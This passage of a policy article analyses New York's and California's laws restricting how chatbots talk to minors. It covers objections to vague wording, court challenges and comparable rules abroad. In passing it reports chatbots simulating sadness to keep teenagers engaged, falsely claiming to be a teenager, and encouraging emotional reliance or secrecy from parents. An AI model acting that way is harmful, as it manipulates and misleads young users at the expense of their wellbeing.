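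| "i'm always around" | Probably forbidden, because it implies a relationship | Possibly covered as encouragement to rely on the chatbot emotionally |
| "ngl" | Allowed | Allowed |
| "you're right, just quit" | Probably forbidden as sycophancy or opinion | Probably allowed, because agreement is not praise |
| "your parents don't need to know" | Possibly forbidden | Covered only if the teenager has a health or safety concern |

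The laws most clearly cover the false age and, in New York, the claimed friendship. The advice to keep the decision from the parents could do the most harm, but the laws are much less clear about it. New York's ban on secrecy concerns chats with the chatbot, so advice to hide something else would be forbidden only if it counted as discouraging the teenager from seeking help. California's rule would apply if the teenager were quitting because of an injury or a bullying coach, but the chatbot agreed before finding out the reason.

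Whether a reply is formal or slangy doesn't affect its legality. The formal reply "Your decision is sound, and there is no need to inform your parents" might still break New York's rule on opinions, and it raises the same question about discouraging help. The slangy reply that advised the teenager to work out what was wrong and tell their parents would probably be legal in both states.

Slang can still introduce a forbidden statement. "ngl that coach sounds awful" would probably break New York's law because it expresses an opinion, not because it uses "ngl". A company could have its chatbot ask "did something happen with the coach or the team?" instead, which keeps the casual tone but asks about facts.

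That question would be legally safer in New York than "are you feeling upset?", which might count as an unprompted question about emotions. A cautious company might remove both questions. ChatGPT's teenage mode already asks far fewer questions in conversations about mental health, and New York's law gives companies another reason to avoid them.

### Are the rules too vague or too broad?

Business groups criticized earlier versions of New York's bill, and some of their objections no longer apply. In the memo *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, The Business Council, New York's main business association, objected to a ban on first-person pronouns, which would have stopped a shopping assistant from saying "I found three options for you." The council also opposed lawsuits by individuals and liability for developers with no direct relationship to users. The final text has no pronoun ban and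 no right for individuals to sue, and it holds only operators and the people who control their compliance responsible.

The Business Council objected that the bill would cover tutoring, reading and accessibility tools that pose none of the dangers of a companion chatbot, and that objection still applies to the law. Pupils who cannot afford a private tutor would lose most if companies withdrew these tools. Companies don't have to withdraw them, since a tutoring chatbot can explain fractions without claiming to be human or remembering a pupil's private life. But a good tutor remembers that a pupil finds fractions stressful, and a company can't be sure whether that is a "matter personal to the user".

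The council's example of an opinion is a tutor that says, "I think you did a great job on that answer." Under the final text, this could count as an opinion, flattery or both. The council's complaint that a chatbot could not ask "How can I help you today?" is much weaker, because that question isn't about emotions.

CCIA argued that companies cannot tell in advance whether their products comply with such subjective terms. It warned that a ban on encouraging people to isolate themselves might cover basic public health advice. A court would be unlikely to read the law that way, but a company might still train its chatbot to avoid the subject. CCIA also said the bill could push minors towards foreign or underground companion chatbots, but nobody has measured this risk.

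The association wanted the law to protect only children under 13, the cutoff in federal children's privacy law. That cutoff would have excluded Juliana Peralta, Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, who were aged 13 to 16. A better compromise would give 16- and 17-year-olds a little more freedom, as California does by letting them continue stored conversations under certain conditions.

The Future of Privacy Forum, which studies data protection and is less hostile to regulation, also thinks New York's wording is too loose. Its analyst Justine Gluck asked "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, Associated Press). Gluck told LaCasse that California had built a system of assessments, testing and audits, while New York relied on broad bans (*New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot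 safety bill*).

Vagueness matters more than usual here because companies have just nine weeks between the signing and the start date. The attorney general could clear up much of the vagueness with regulations that give examples of permitted and forbidden replies.

### Why did the sponsors want broad rules?

Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors*, a fact sheet supporting an earlier version of the bill, makes the best argument for covering general-purpose chatbots. A child may start by using one for homework, move on to personal problems, and then take the replies as advice from "a trusted friend" instead of a machine. A law that covered only products sold as companions would not apply to these conversations.

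A survey by the research organisation RAND supports the argument. In the survey, 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21 had used chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Character.AI and Meta AI for help when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed (Yanes, 2026, *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human*). Most of these chatbots are not sold mainly as companions.

The rules on emotion have a similar basis. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) reported that the sponsor's memo described chatbots that simulate sadness when young users abandon them. In experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, such pressure at goodbye kept adults talking. These results are good evidence for banning emotional appeals, but they do not justify banning a chatbot from giving its opinion of a novel, which New York prohibited in the same clause.

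Assemblymember Alex Bores, who sponsored the bill with Senator Kristen Gonzalez, argued that lawmakers had to regulate chatbots to prevent more deaths like Raine's, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. The Assembly passed the bill unanimously. California's bill had similar support, and in the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*, the legislators who wrote it called it the most comprehensive law of its kind in the country. Lawmakers in both parties evidently preferred the risk of overly cautious chatbots to waiting for better evidence.

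The sponsors could also answer the charge of vagueness by noting that precise bans are easy to evade. If the law forbade only the words "I am your friend", a company could have its chatbot say "I've always got your back" instead. But this argument supports New York's phrase "stating or implying" more than it supports an undefined ban on flattery.

### Could the courts or the federal government stop these laws?

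No one appears to have challenged New York's chatbot law in court yet. NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, sued the state on 13 November 2026 over a different law, which requires warning labels on social media. *NetChoice Sues New York* (Foster, 2026) explains that the group objects to the state forcing websites to carry the state's messages. The chatbot law mostly forbids speech instead of requiring it, so a challenge would need a different argument.

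Such a challenge would probably begin with the rule on opinions. Courts are usually suspicious of laws that restrict speech because of its content, and they often require the state to show that a law serves a compelling purpose and restricts no more speech than necessary. Protecting children from manipulation could meet the first requirement. The rule may fail the second, because protecting children from manipulation doesn't seem to require stopping a 17-year-old from asking a chatbot which of two poems is better.

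Adults have a separate argument against the laws, because they must pass an age check before a chatbot can give them its opinion. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld age checks for pornography sites, but a chatbot's opinion of a poem is very different from pornography. The ban on claiming to be human should be easier to defend, since a state can normally stop a company's product from misleading children about what it is. New York's ban is harder to defend this way because it also covers openly fictional characters.

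Recent court decisions have given the states some encouragement. In June 2026 the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit upheld an Ohio law restricting minors' use of social media. Mike Masnick argues in Techdirt's *Netchoice stories* that the judges gave in to a moral panic and ignored evidence that social media's effects on children are mixed. The decision doesn't bind courts in New York or California.

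A successful challenge might not end either law. Each has a clause meant to preserve the rest of the law if a court strikes down one part, so New York could lose its ban on opinions but keep its ban on encouraging self-harm.

Federal law could pre-empt, or override, these state laws, but it has not yet done so. President Trump has warned states not to regulate AI, but Levy reports that Congress has done little to regulate it. In an executive order of December 2025, Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked for proposals for a national framework. The order cannot repeal a state law, and in it Trump said the framework should not override lawful state protections for children. New York's and California's laws are therefore better protected than most state AI rules, though a company could still argue that they burden trade between states.

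### The FTC's inquiry and rules in other countries

The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry into companion chatbots, opened in September 2025, doesn't forbid anything. The commission ordered seven companies to explain how they make money from engagement, develop and approve characters, test for harm before and after launch, and enforce age limits. The answers about characters could be the most useful for judging youthful personas, because companies rarely publish their reasons for choosing them.

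Australia regulates what chatbots show minors more than how they talk. The country's online safety regulator registered industry codes in September 2025, and they took effect in March 2026. The codes require companies to stop companion chatbots from having sexual conversations with children or giving them material that encourages self-harm, and to check ages where a chatbot can produce such content. A chatbot would not break these codes just by telling a 14-year-old that it was their best friend.

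A draft that China's internet regulator published in December 2025 came closer to New York's approach. It covered AI that imitates a human personality and interacts emotionally with users. It proposed a special mode for minors, a guardian's consent before a child could use a service for emotional companionship, and reminders after two hours of continuous use. It would also bar companies from aiming to replace users' social lives or make users dependent. This last rule would cover a companion chatbot's purpose even if each reply were harmless, but a regulator would need evidence of what the company intended.

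In February 2023, Italy's privacy regulator used data-protection law to order the companion app Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing replies unsuitable for children and the lack of any real age check. In 2025 it fined the developer, Luka, €5 million for failings that included having no proper legal basis for using people's data. Regulators can use this approach without defining flattery or friendship, and Italy acted more than two years before California passed SB 243. But a company could satisfy the privacy rules and still give a teenager a chatbot that claims to be 16.
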